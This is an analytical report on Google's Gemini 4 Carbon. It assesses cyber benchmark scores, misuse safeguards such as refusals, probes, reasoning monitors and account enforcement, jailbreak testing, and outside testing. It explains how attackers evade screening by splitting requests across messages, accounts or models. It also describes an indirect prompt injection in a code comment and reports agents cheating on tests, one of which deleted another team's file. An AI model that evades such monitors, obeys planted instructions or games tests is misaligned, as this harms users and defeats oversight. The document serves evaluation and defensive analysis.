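Kavukcuoglu's launch post describes Carbon as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Long-horizon capabilities let a model keep working towards a goal through many steps, which is useful both for repairing a large program and for carrying out a long attack. This description doesn't establish whether Carbon reached the CCL, because the best available model could still give attackers too little help to reach that level.

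The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by the site's "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff", reports that Google obtained Carbon's public cyber scores with the model's guardrails off. If so, the scores are more relevant to the CCL than scores obtained with the guardrails on, but they still don't show how much the model would help with a whole attack.

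There is no published finding on Carbon, so Argon is the best guide. Assuming Carbon can help attackers at least as much as Argon can, Carbon has reached the CCL if Argon has. If Argon has not, Carbon may or may not have reached it.

The same reasoning works with probabilities. The chance that Carbon has reached the CCL equals the chance that Argon has, plus the chance that the threshold lies above Argon's ability but not above Carbon's. To use invented numbers, if there is a 30% chance that Argon has reached the CCL and a 15% chance that the threshold lies between the two models, the chance for Carbon is 45%. Carbon's chance can't be lower than 30%, however small the difference between the models.

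This depends on Carbon being at least as useful to attackers as Argon, which Google hasn't quite said. Part of the improvement Google describes is in writing fixes, which is of little direct use to attackers, and training a model specially for some tasks can make it worse at others. If Carbon were much worse than Argon at moving through a network or avoiding detection, it might help less with a whole attack. But this seems unlikely, because finding and exploiting flaws is often one of the most expensive parts of an attack, and long-horizon ability helps with nearly every part.

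A higher price could also reduce how much a model helps an attacker, because the attacker saves the cost of the human work the model replaces minus the cost of running it. This would reverse the conclusion only if Carbon were so expensive that attackers were better off with Argon, despite Carbon's greater skill.

Reassuring results for Argon do not carry over to Carbon in the same way. Carbon might pass a harder test, such as one with active defenders, even if Argon failed it, and might complete a particular step without an expert's help even if Argon needed it.

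Argon reportedly completed all 12 attacks in the test, so the test can't show how much more capable Carbon is. Google could measure the difference by using harder attacks or by comparing the time, computing and human help each model needed to complete the existing ones.

The FSF does not clearly require Google to do this. For a later version of an existing model, Google may run lighter versions of its tests "to confirm a model remains below" a threshold. That makes sense when the earlier model was clearly below the threshold. But if Google can't say that Argon was below the cyber CCL, a light test can't confirm that Carbon remains below it.

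If Google instead treated Argon as having reached the CCL, Carbon could not trigger a higher cyber level, because the FSF doesn't have one. Google would then have to account for the added danger when judging the remaining risk. It says this judgement may take into account "capability improvements after the risk assessment". Google would therefore need to re-examine any argument that Argon's safeguards were strong enough before applying it to Carbon, because each successful jailbreak would give an attacker the help of a more capable model.

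## What the published cyber benchmarks measure

Google ran Carbon on three outside benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and published the scores. These give some idea of how much stronger Carbon is than Argon.

The benchmarks roughly follow the steps in the earlier example of the image program that doesn't check caption length. In SEC-bench Pro, the model has to produce something like the broken picture that crashes the program. In ExploitGym, it starts with such a picture and has to turn it into a working exploit. In CWE-bench, it has to write the patch.

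Google DeepMind compares Carbon with Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two of Anthropic's Claude models:

| Benchmark | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (finding) | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | – | – |
| ExploitGym (exploiting) | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | – |
| CWE-bench (patching) | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |

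Carbon has the highest score on all three benchmarks, but some of its leads are small enough to be luck. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, chance typically moves its score by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Carbon this is about 4.5 percentage points on CWE-bench, which has 100 tasks, and 1.7 points on each of the two larger benchmarks. Carbon's 3-point lead over Argon in patching could therefore be luck, but its 12.8-point lead in exploitation is far too large for that.

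### SEC-bench Pro

Researchers at the University of Illinois built SEC-bench Pro from 344 real vulnerabilities that developers had already disclosed and fixed (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 103 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages, and 104 were in SpiderMonkey, its counterpart in Firefox. The other 137 were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Google had paid more than $1.5 million in rewards to the people who reported the V8 flaws.

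In a typical task, the agent gets the source code of an old version of V8. The instructions specify which part of the code to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what type of error it should cause, but not the flaw's exact location or the input that first triggered it. The agent reads the code, forms a theory about what might go wrong, and writes a short JavaScript program to test it. Usually nothing happens, so the agent revises the theory and tries again, within a limit of 90 minutes. The rules forbid testing the software with large numbers of random inputs, so the agent has to reason about the code.

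The agent succeeds only if its program causes a crash through the intended flaw rather than a different bug. To check this, the graders run the program on the vulnerable version of the software, a version with the original patch, and the latest version. An AI judge then reads the results and decides whether the intended flaw caused the crash.

The choice of grading method can halve a score. A simpler and more common rule accepts an answer if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 106 of the Linux tasks, and this rule would have rejected 56 of those correct answers, for instance because the patched version still crashed on a closely related bug. The AI judge accepted 97.2% of correct answers across all the models in the study, and 99.1% of the answers it accepted were correct.

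The agent is told in advance that the program has a flaw, what type it is and roughly where to look, so Carbon's 88.2% does not mean that it would find 88.2% of the flaws in a program. Someone who reviews a new program has none of this information and also has to deal with false alarms. Still, agents in the study did find two previously unknown flaws in V8, so the skill is useful outside the benchmark.

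Memorization may also have raised the scores. The original reports are public, and a model released in October could have been trained on some of them. The best model in the May study, GPT-5.5, solved 58.4% of the tasks. It is hard to tell how much of the rise since then comes from better reasoning without testing on a new set of flaws.

Google's figure of 88.2% can't come from a single run on the full set of 344 tasks, because solving 303 gives 88.1% and solving 304 gives 88.4%. Google may have averaged several runs or used a different selection of tasks. Neither would be improper, but either would affect comparisons with other published scores.

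### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks, also drawn from real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as video software, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The benchmark is less independent of Google than the others, since three of its authors work there. Other authors work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The academic authors designed the benchmark, and the companies gave feedback and helped run some of the tests.

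The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The target computer holds a secret string, called a flag, that the agent has no permission to read. To read it, the agent has to run code on the computer with privileges it shouldn't have. An AI judge then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. The count of 120 is better for comparing models on the same problem, but the count of 210 may be the better guide to danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

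An agent may need many steps to succeed. In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line file that crashed a special version of V8 made for developers but caused only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent worked out the underlying mistake, found a way to exploit it in the ordinary version, and gradually gained more control until it could run a command that revealed the flag. It could not do this when the researchers switched on V8's standard defences.

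The researchers switched off such defences for their main results. When they switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, successes fell from 157 to 45 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind does not state in its table which setting it used for Carbon. If the defences were off, Carbon's 54.8%, or about 492 tasks, overstates its success against well-protected software. If Carbon's exploits survived at the same rates as the other two models' exploits, about 86 to 141 would still work. That is a rough guess, since a stronger model may also be better at getting past defences.

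Other features of the test make the scores understate what models can do. The agents in the original study had one attempt at each task, a limit of two hours and no specialised tools. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers gave it six hours. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, in which case no model could score 100%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model that Google judged to be below the cyber CCL, solved 12 of the 898 tasks in the original study, or 1.3%. Argon solved 42.0%, or about 377. Google may have used more generous settings for Argon, but those are unlikely to explain most of the thirtyfold increase. The increase may help explain why Google could no longer rule out that its newer model had reached the CCL.

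### CWE-bench

Collinear AI (2026), which sells tests and training environments to AI developers, launched CWE-bench in September. The benchmark has 100 tasks in which an agent must repair known types of vulnerability in open-source software. They cover 54 types of weakness from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Collinear AI describes the tasks as "held-out", which means that developers should not be able to train their models on them.

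Collinear AI designed the tasks so that a model can't pass just by remembering a published fix. One task concerns tokens, which keep a user logged in. A revoked token should stop working everywhere, but in this program it still worked in several places. All but one of these were publicly documented, and Collinear AI had added the other. Three of four leading agents fixed the documented places but missed the new one, and got no credit.

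That rule is sensible, because fixing two flaws does little good if an attacker can still get in through a third. But in its announcement, the company doesn't explain what checks a patch has to pass, and those checks can greatly affect patching scores. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises work by researchers who found that many tests only check whether the original crash has gone away, which inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. A patch that made the image program reject every captioned picture would pass such a test but ruin the program. The researchers also found that about one in four of the agents' fixes reproduced a developer's patch from memory. The token example suggests that Collinear AI guards against memorised fixes, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the company checks that the repaired program still works.

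When CWE-bench launched, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 47 of the 100 tasks on its first attempt, and 18 tasks had not been solved by any model. Eight weeks later, Google reported a score of 71 for Carbon. At that rate, almost three in ten of its patches fail, so a defender still needs people or good tests to check them.

### Tests without guardrails

Google ran all three benchmarks without guardrails, according to Pogorelec, so refusals had less chance to hide the model's skill.

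Wang and colleagues showed how much guardrails can lower a score. They ran most of their tests through programmes that let approved researchers use models without the usual filters. GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits without the filters. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked most attempts before the agent ran any tools, and no attempt got as far as exploiting anything.

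In the SEC-bench Pro study, Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 because guardrails blocked the newer Claude models they could access. Guardrails might also explain why Google's table has no SEC-bench Pro scores for Anthropic's models.

Carbon's scores estimate what it could do if its safeguards failed, for example because someone found a reliable jailbreak or stole the weights. They don't show what the public can get from Carbon. If the safeguards work well, an ordinary customer who asks for a working exploit may get nothing. The scores indicate how much harm a safeguard failure could allow, but the overall risk also depends on how likely such a failure is, which they don't measure.

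"Without guardrails" can also mean either that the developer switched off the filters that inspect requests and answers, or that it tested a version of the model that had never learned to refuse. With only the filters off, a model may still refuse because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did on 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. If Google only switched off the filters, Carbon may be more skilled than its exploitation score suggests. Refusals probably have little effect on the patching score, since a model has few reasons to refuse to repair a program.

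### Claims from Google's own teams

Google also reported results from internal tests. Carbon's success rate at writing secure code was more than twice Argon's. The Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than another lab's large frontier model. Constantin notes that Google did not name that model. Wiz, Google's cloud security business, reported that Carbon led its tests of web penetration testing, which involves probing websites and applications for weaknesses an attacker could use.

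The first two claims are ratios, so they don't show how often Carbon succeeds. If its success rate on secure code rose from 3% to 7%, the rate more than doubled, but the model still fails nearly every time. A rise from 40% to 85% would also be more than a doubling, and developers could then rely on Carbon for much more of their work. Google could settle this by publishing the two rates.

Chrome's comparison is harder to interpret. If "ten times better" refers to success rates, the other model succeeded at most 10% of the time, because Carbon can't exceed 100%. Yet on CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were within four points of Carbon. Chrome may have set a much higher standard for a good fix, or its code may be unusually difficult. The other model may have been old, or its guardrails may have stopped it from working on security flaws. If guardrails were the reason, the comparison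 would help a defender choose between the two products but would be little evidence of the models' skill.

To check these claims, a reader would need to know how many tasks there were, where they came from, which models and settings Google compared, and who judged the fixes. It would also help to know whether the people judging the Chrome fixes knew which model had written them.

Google DeepMind (2026) gave more detail in July, when it described testing 3.5 Flash Cyber, a smaller security model, on the system that scans new changes to Chrome's code. The flaws in that test were not public, so the model could not have learned about them in training. A similar description would make the claim about Carbon much more informative.

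Wiz's public leaderboard, the *Cyber Model Arena*, ranks models on several kinds of security task, including web security. In an edition that predates Carbon's release, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.6% on web security and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.9%. These scores are consistent with a set of 31 tasks, with 16 and 13 solved. Wiz may have used a different test for Carbon, but if the set was that small, each task would be worth more than three percentage points and a narrow lead would mean little.

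Argon came third with 77.9% on Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard*, an outside evaluation that uses a different set of tasks. This supports Google's view of Argon as a strong security model, but it isn't a test of Carbon.

### Which scores favour attackers

Some of these skills help one side more than the other:

| Skill | Result for Carbon | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws | CWE-bench, Chrome's comparison | Defenders |
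| Writing secure code | Google's internal tests | Defenders |
| Exploiting flaws | ExploitGym | Attackers, on balance |
| Finding flaws | SEC-bench Pro | Cannot be assigned |
| Probing websites | Wiz's tests | Cannot be assigned |

Exploitation is the most debatable entry, since defenders use exploits too. But a defender can often repair a flaw without a full exploit, while an attacker needs one to take over a computer through that flaw. Finding flaws and probing websites can be offensive or defensive, depending on whether the person has permission and what they do with the result.

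Carbon improved on Argon most in exploitation and least in patching, which counts against the idea that Carbon is mainly a better repair tool. This does not prove that Carbon helps attackers more than defenders overall, because points on different benchmarks are not equivalent.

Carbon's 71.0% for patching on CWE-bench does not necessarily make up for its 54.8% for exploitation, because a defender has to deal with every flaw and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides know about them. The defender uses Carbon to fix seven, close to that patching rate. An attacker with the same model then tries the other three, with a 54.8% chance of exploiting each. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.452³, or about 91%. With no patches it would have been almost 100%, so fixing seven of the ten flaws lowers the attacker's chance by only about nine percentage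 points.

If the attacker has a weaker model that can exploit each flaw only 10% of the time, the chance of a break-in is about 65% with all ten flaws open and 27% with three. The same seven patches then prevent more than half of the break-ins. Partial patching helps most when exploitation is unreliable, so each unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous as models get better at exploitation.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Carbon would probably do worse against real defences, and the flaws it can't fix may be hard to exploit too. A defender can also try again or ask a person to repair the remaining three. But the example is too optimistic in counting a flaw as fixed as soon as Carbon writes a patch, before anyone has reviewed or installed it.

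### Newer models

Carbon's lead in finding flaws did not last long. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced a lower-cost Google model on 18 November, three weeks after he announced Carbon. Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%. Both are close enough to Carbon's 88.2% that chance could explain the differences. But Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports Google's claim that Neon completes tasks three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost. If so, finding flaws of this kind became cheaper within a month.

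SEC-bench Pro is also close to saturated. A model that scores 90.5% fails only about 33 of the 344 tasks, and some of those may be faulty or nearly impossible within the time limit. Future models will probably score similarly even if their abilities differ a lot.

Neon scored 70.7% on a second version of CWE-bench, a test of patching, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 66.0%. Google DeepMind lists Carbon's score only under the benchmark's original name, so it is unclear whether the two Gemini models were tested on the same tasks.

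Google DeepMind lists a different exploitation benchmark for Neon, WebExploitBench, on which Neon scored 51.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%. It lists no ExploitGym score for Neon and no WebExploitBench score for Carbon, so Neon and Carbon can't be compared on exploitation, the skill where Carbon had improved most over Argon.

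## The safeguards against offensive misuse and how they were tested

Google ran those benchmarks without Carbon's guardrails, but paying customers get the model with them on, so an attacker has to get past them to use the model's skill. In its report on Argon, Google describes three layers of protection against malicious users: training the model to refuse, safeguards at "inference time" (while the model is answering), and monitoring after launch, with action against accounts.

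Google says Carbon builds on the same framework. Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, writes that Carbon has an improved version of Argon's guardrails. But the improvements she describes concern invented facts, cheating and hidden instructions, not customers who want help with an attack. Google also planned to refine the guardrails before Carbon's wide release, so Argon's layers are probably a fair guide to how Carbon's work but a poor guide to their effectiveness.

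### Training the model to refuse

Developers typically teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline, alongside similar ones it should answer. *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* (Colantuoni, 2026) reports that Argon refused dangerous requests, such as ones to write exploit code, in Google's internal evaluations.

Trained refusals work best against people who ask openly. This is useful because many would-be attackers lack the skill and patience to disguise what they want. Refusals work less well when a request looks like ordinary work. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini Analysis (Defender's View)* describes Gemini as strongest at refusing single messages, and says attackers have therefore turned to spreading a request over several messages, each of which can pass for routine debugging. Future AGI sells extra protection for AI models,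 so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the point is plausible for any model that learned to refuse mainly from single requests.

Refusal is also the only one of the three layers that would remain if someone stole the model's weights, and the thieves could remove it with further training.

The safeguards hinder defenders, who use working exploits to decide which of 200 suspected flaws to fix first. Google let vetted defenders use Argon without guardrails, according to Kovacs, but most software maintainers are not in that group.

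### Checks while the model answers

Colantuoni describes three real-time checks that Google added to Argon against jailbreaks. One analyses each request together with the conversation so far. Another uses components inside the model to detect requests that only seem harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can cut off a conversation that becomes dangerous.

The obvious way to catch a request spread over several messages is to read the whole conversation, and Future AGI says Argon's screening does this to look for signs of cyber and biological misuse. But someone can also divide the work between separate conversations, accounts or companies' models, so no single conversation contains the whole plan.

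Colantuoni doesn't explain how the internal components work. They may be what researchers call probes, small programs that read the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Probes are meant to work even when users disguise their wording, because the model still has to work out what they are asking for in order to help. If its internal calculations for a disguised request resemble those for an open one, the probe can detect both. It may fail on disguises very different from the examples its developers used. It also can't detect a purpose that is nowhere in the conversation, because the model's calculations will be the same if an attacker and a maintainer send the same file with the same question.

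Monitoring the model's reasoning helps when the danger appears only after the model starts work. For example, a user might ask for help with a crash, and the model might then begin planning how to take over the computer. Monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is doing. It also depends on the monitor interrupting early enough, because the user may keep any part of an exploit that the model has already produced.

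Several checks stop more attacks than one, but the gain is smaller if the same trick defeats them all. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 0.8% of attacks get past all three, but close to 20% do if one disguise works against every check. Adding checks also blocks more harmless requests. Three unrelated checks that each stop 1% of them will together stop about 3%.

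Carbon inherited these real-time defences, but Pogorelec doesn't report whether Google retrained the filters for it. Google may have needed to, because a model that can work for days on one task produces far longer conversations, and a probe that reads one model's internal calculations may not work on another's.

### Monitoring and action against accounts

Google's remaining layer of safeguards works after the model has answered. A company can look across many conversations for patterns that no single one would show, such as an account asking about the same hospital's network every day for a week, and then restrict or close the account.

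Closing accounts can stop attackers who have got past the other safeguards, but only after they have received some help. That delay is a serious problem if the attacker needed only one exploit, since they keep it after the account is closed. It matters less in a long campaign, where losing an account in the second week may ruin the plan. Attackers can also open new accounts, use stolen ones, or spread their requests across enough accounts that none stands out.

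Pogorelec doesn't list account enforcement among Carbon's protections. The omission probably means little, since account enforcement belongs to the service through which Google sells its models rather than to any one model.

### Why defenders complain of refusals

Real attacks are rare among the requests a popular model receives, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags are harmless. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 10 million requests are malicious. A filter catches 95% of these, or 950, and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, or 99,990. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 101,000 flagged requests comes from an attacker.

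The company can adjust the filter, but only by exchanging one kind of mistake for the other:

| Invented setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 3% | 990 | 10 | 299,970 | 0.3% |
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 9,999 | 7.4% |

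Moving from the original to the strict setting stops 40 more attacks and blocks about 200,000 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the attackers could do with the model's help. It probably isn't worthwhile for a weak model, but it might be for one that can write working exploits for a hospital's software.

A wrongful-flag rate of 1% is an average, and the rate for security defenders can be much higher. People who ask for recipes will almost never trigger a cyber filter, while people who ask about memory errors will trigger it constantly. If defenders send 50,000 harmless requests, half a percent of all harmless requests, and the original filter flags 60% of them, defenders receive 30,000 wrongful flags, almost a third of all wrongful flags. The rate for everyone else is about 0.7%. A company could therefore truthfully report that its filter correctly handles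 about 99% of harmless requests even if it blocks most of a security engineer's work.

Wrongful blocks are more likely to interrupt long tasks. If an agent has to send 50 requests to repair a program, even a 1% chance of a wrongful block on each request gives it a 39% chance of at least one interruption.

One remedy is to send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check. If this second check clears 98% of the harmless requests and confirms 90% of the attacks, the company blocks 855 attackers and about 2,000 innocent users, so about 30% of the blocks are now correct. However, the company misses another 95 attacks, on top of the original 50, and has to check 101,000 requests twice.

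Another option is to wait for repeated flags before acting against an account. A typical harmless user of the original filter has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged three times in a row, while an attacker has an 86% chance. But a defender whose requests the filter flags 60% of the time has more than a one-in-five chance. In this kind of monitoring, a professional who probes clients' websites looks much like an attacker, however long the monitor runs. To tell them apart, the company needs to know who the customer is, which is one of the arguments for trusted access.

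Outside testers have begun to measure both kinds of mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. Counting only refusals would give the highest score to a model that refused everything. The index gives refusals more weight because the harms are severe. Its current version covers offensive cyber, but only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scoring easier but leaves out the requests that defenders complain are refused, such as one for an exploit against their own software.

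A company can also tell customers what its safeguards are meant to block. In a post about making its Claude Fable 5 model available again, Anthropic listed the types of harm its cyber filters are, and are not, designed to prevent. Such a list lets defenders check before starting a job whether the model is likely to refuse it. It also lets outside testers tell whether a filter failed or the company chose to allow the request. The list helps attackers somewhat too, though they could learn much of it by trying requests on the model.

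### Published tests of the misuse safeguards

Google's Argon report has separate sections on "coverage" and "adversarial robustness", each with a part on cyber. Coverage presumably means whether the safeguards respond to the full range of undisguised dangerous requests. Robustness is whether they still work against jailbreaks. A filter can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might recognise every type of attack but miss requests with a simple disguise, or handle disguised requests very well but have no training on one type of attack.

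The press coverage reports results without figures. Colantuoni writes that Argon refused requests for exploit code in Google's internal evaluations, but he doesn't say how often it refused, how many prompts were used, who attacked the safeguards, or for how long. He also reports that Argon blocked more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than earlier models did. That improvement may not extend to cyber, where harmless and harmful requests are much harder to separate.

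Google does not appear to have published any test of Carbon's safeguards against malicious users. None of the safety figures Pogorelec and Deutscher report for Carbon comes from such a test.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an outside AI safety research organisation, tested an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three other companies' models under identical conditions. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

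The cost of a jailbreak is a useful measure because we can compare it with the attacker's gain. In the earlier hypothetical attack, the model saved the attackers $54,000, so a $300 jailbreak would hardly have discouraged them. But the summary figure covers three kinds of attack, and the cost for cyber attacks alone may have been different.

The result is also from July, before either Gemini 4 model existed. Google had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the cyber CCL, so weak safeguards mattered less for that model than they would for Carbon. Argon's real-time screening may well have raised the cost. Still, FAR.AI published its results with a minimum standard made up only of defences that other developers already used, which suggests that Google could have protected the older model better.

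A model that withstands one test can still have serious weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, helped with cyberattacks under a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of forbidden request). The article also says that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

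The closest figures for a Gemini 4 model cover chemical and biological weapons, not cyber misuse. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. A single jailbreak attempt on Neon, the cheaper model Google announced after Carbon, had a 5.7% chance of success for requests about chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chances were 1.4% and 2.9%.

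Attackers can try again, so their chance of succeeding at least once is higher than these per-attempt rates. If each attempt has an independent 5.7% chance, someone who makes ten has a 44% chance of at least one success. In practice attempts aren't independent, because a person who finds one working method can reuse it and a person with no good ideas may never succeed. In Gray Swan's public contests, participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models. Of those attempts, 2.8% worked, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

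Gray Swan's tracker also has a report on Carbon, dated 10 November. The tracker's four catastrophic risk areas are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cyber misuse isn't among them, although a more general area called "Security" may include some of it. Even an excellent chemical or biological result would be weak evidence about cyber misuse.

### Results that measure something else

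Google did publish several reassuring numbers about Carbon, and a reader could easily take them for evidence that the model resists misuse:

| Measure | Result for Carbon | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.0% of attacks succeeded (Argon: 0.7%) | Attacks on the user |
| Cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks | 0.4% attempted, 0% successful | The model's own conduct |
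| Alerts about serious misaligned behaviour | Down almost 80% | The model's own conduct |
| Actions beyond the scope of the task | Down 26% | The model's own conduct |
| "Under-service" | Down 29% | The model's own conduct |
| Unsupported claims | About half as many as Argon | The model's own conduct |

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, a defender might ask Carbon to examine a suspicious program, and the program's author might have used a code comment to instruct any AI model to send the defender's passwords elsewhere. Carbon should ignore the comment and carry on with the defender's task. This benefits defenders, who regularly have to give their tools hostile material.

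Resistance to hidden instructions offers no protection against a user who is an attacker. Such a user doesn't need to hide instructions in a document, because the model already treats what they type as the user's instructions. A model could score 0.0% by ignoring every hidden instruction and still help its user with a break-in.

A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model is immune, even to the attacks the benchmark covers. If the benchmark had 1,000 attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still resist them all about one time in twenty. By December Gray Swan was publishing results from version 2.0 of the benchmark, and neither Pogorelec nor Deutscher says which version produced Google's figure.

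The cheating rate measures how often Carbon takes shortcuts on coding tasks, such as tampering with the test instead of fixing the program. Rates vary a lot between tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's own version, which tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. On this test, Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model, in 18.6%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carbon's 0.4% on Terminal-Bench therefore shouldn't count as a general cheating rate for the model, let alone for the Gemini 4 family.

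The misalignment alerts come from coding work with Google's own teams, where a monitor checks for serious conflicts between the model's actions and the intent of its instructions. Carbon may have behaved better than Argon, or the monitor may have been worse at detecting Carbon's mistakes. Either way, the instructions came from Google employees doing ordinary work. An agent that faithfully carries out an attacker's instructions isn't misaligned in this sense, so it need not trigger an alert.

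Some of these improvements could help an attacker. Google does not define "under-service" in the figures Pogorelec reports, but the term suggests doing less than the user asked. A model that completes tasks more often, invents fewer facts and doesn't fake its results is more useful to anyone who can get it to cooperate.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Reports on misuse safeguards often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which testers get forbidden help. This rate counts an attempt that produces a vague paragraph the same as one that produces a working exploit.

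The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a scale that grades the severity of a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the user, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026) reported on the proposal in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* on 10 November, the day Google opened Carbon to the public. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first.

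The idea of a shared scale goes back at least to a draft that Anthropic wrote with partners in its Glasswing programme and published with the post on Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, those partners included Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Argon report has a section on how Google already evaluates "jailbreak severity", and a shared scale would let readers compare Google's judgements with those of other companies.

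Two hypothetical jailbreaks illustrate what the criteria add to a simple success rate. Jailbreak A can be copied and pasted by anyone and gets a model to respond to 90% of forbidden requests, but it degrades the model's performance so badly that the resulting exploits almost never work. Jailbreak B takes an expert an afternoon to set up and works for only 2% of forbidden requests, all for one type of exploit, but it leaves the model's skill intact. Although A's success rate is 45 times higher, B is more dangerous to a hospital running software with that type of flaw.

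The result depends on how the scale combines its criteria. Suppose testers rate A at 2 out of 10 for capability, 10 for scope and 10 for ease, and B at 9, 2 and 3. A simple average ranks A above B, at 7.3 to 4.7, which is the same mistake the success rate makes. Companies should therefore publish the separate ratings as well as any total. Narrow jailbreaks have been taken seriously before. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for cyber tasks.

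Because Carbon is much better at exploitation than Argon, the capability criterion means Google couldn't reuse a jailbreak's rating from the Argon report. It would have to confirm that the jailbreak still worked on Carbon and grade it again.

Even a good scale can grade only the jailbreaks that somebody has found. Suppose two companies each report one severe jailbreak, which testers found after ten hours at the first company and 2,000 hours at the second. The ratings would be identical, but the second company's model would be much harder to misuse. To compare the models, readers would need to know how much time and money the testers spent, how skilled they were, and whether they knew how the safeguards worked.

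## Who outside Google tested the models

Google ran or reported most of the tests described so far, and it has a commercial interest in the results. A test by outsiders can be a useful check, but some outside tests are much more independent than others. Four questions help to judge them:

- Who chose the tests?
- What access did the testers have?
- Did they test the model with its safeguards on or off?
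- Who decided what to publish?

A developer that chooses the tests can avoid those most likely to reflect badly on it. A tester with an ordinary account and three days will find less than one with two months, good tools and a view of the model's reasoning. Tests measure what the model can do when the safeguards are off, and what a customer can get from it when they are on.

Even good tests can be useless to the public if the developer controls which results are published. Suppose five outside teams look for a serious weakness, and each has a 50% chance of finding it. There is a 97% chance that at least one team will miss it and write a reassuring report. If the developer can publish that report and withhold the others, readers learn almost nothing from it.

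### Argon's outside testers

Google's report on Argon has a general section on independent external safety testing and another on work with other third parties. It also has about a page on outside testing in each of its sections on cyber, chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation. None of these headings includes a tester's name.

The part of the report on misuse safeguards has no such heading. Outsiders may therefore have tested mainly what Argon could do, while Google's staff tested whether its cyber safeguards worked. Alternatively, Google may have described outside attacks on the safeguards without giving them a heading.

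Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes how outside groups tested that earlier model. It says Google chose the groups for their expertise in areas such as cyber and paid them for their time. They had "black-box" access for several weeks, meaning that they could send the model prompts and read its answers but not examine its inner workings. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but Google published only a summary, without naming them. Argon's testers may have worked on different terms.

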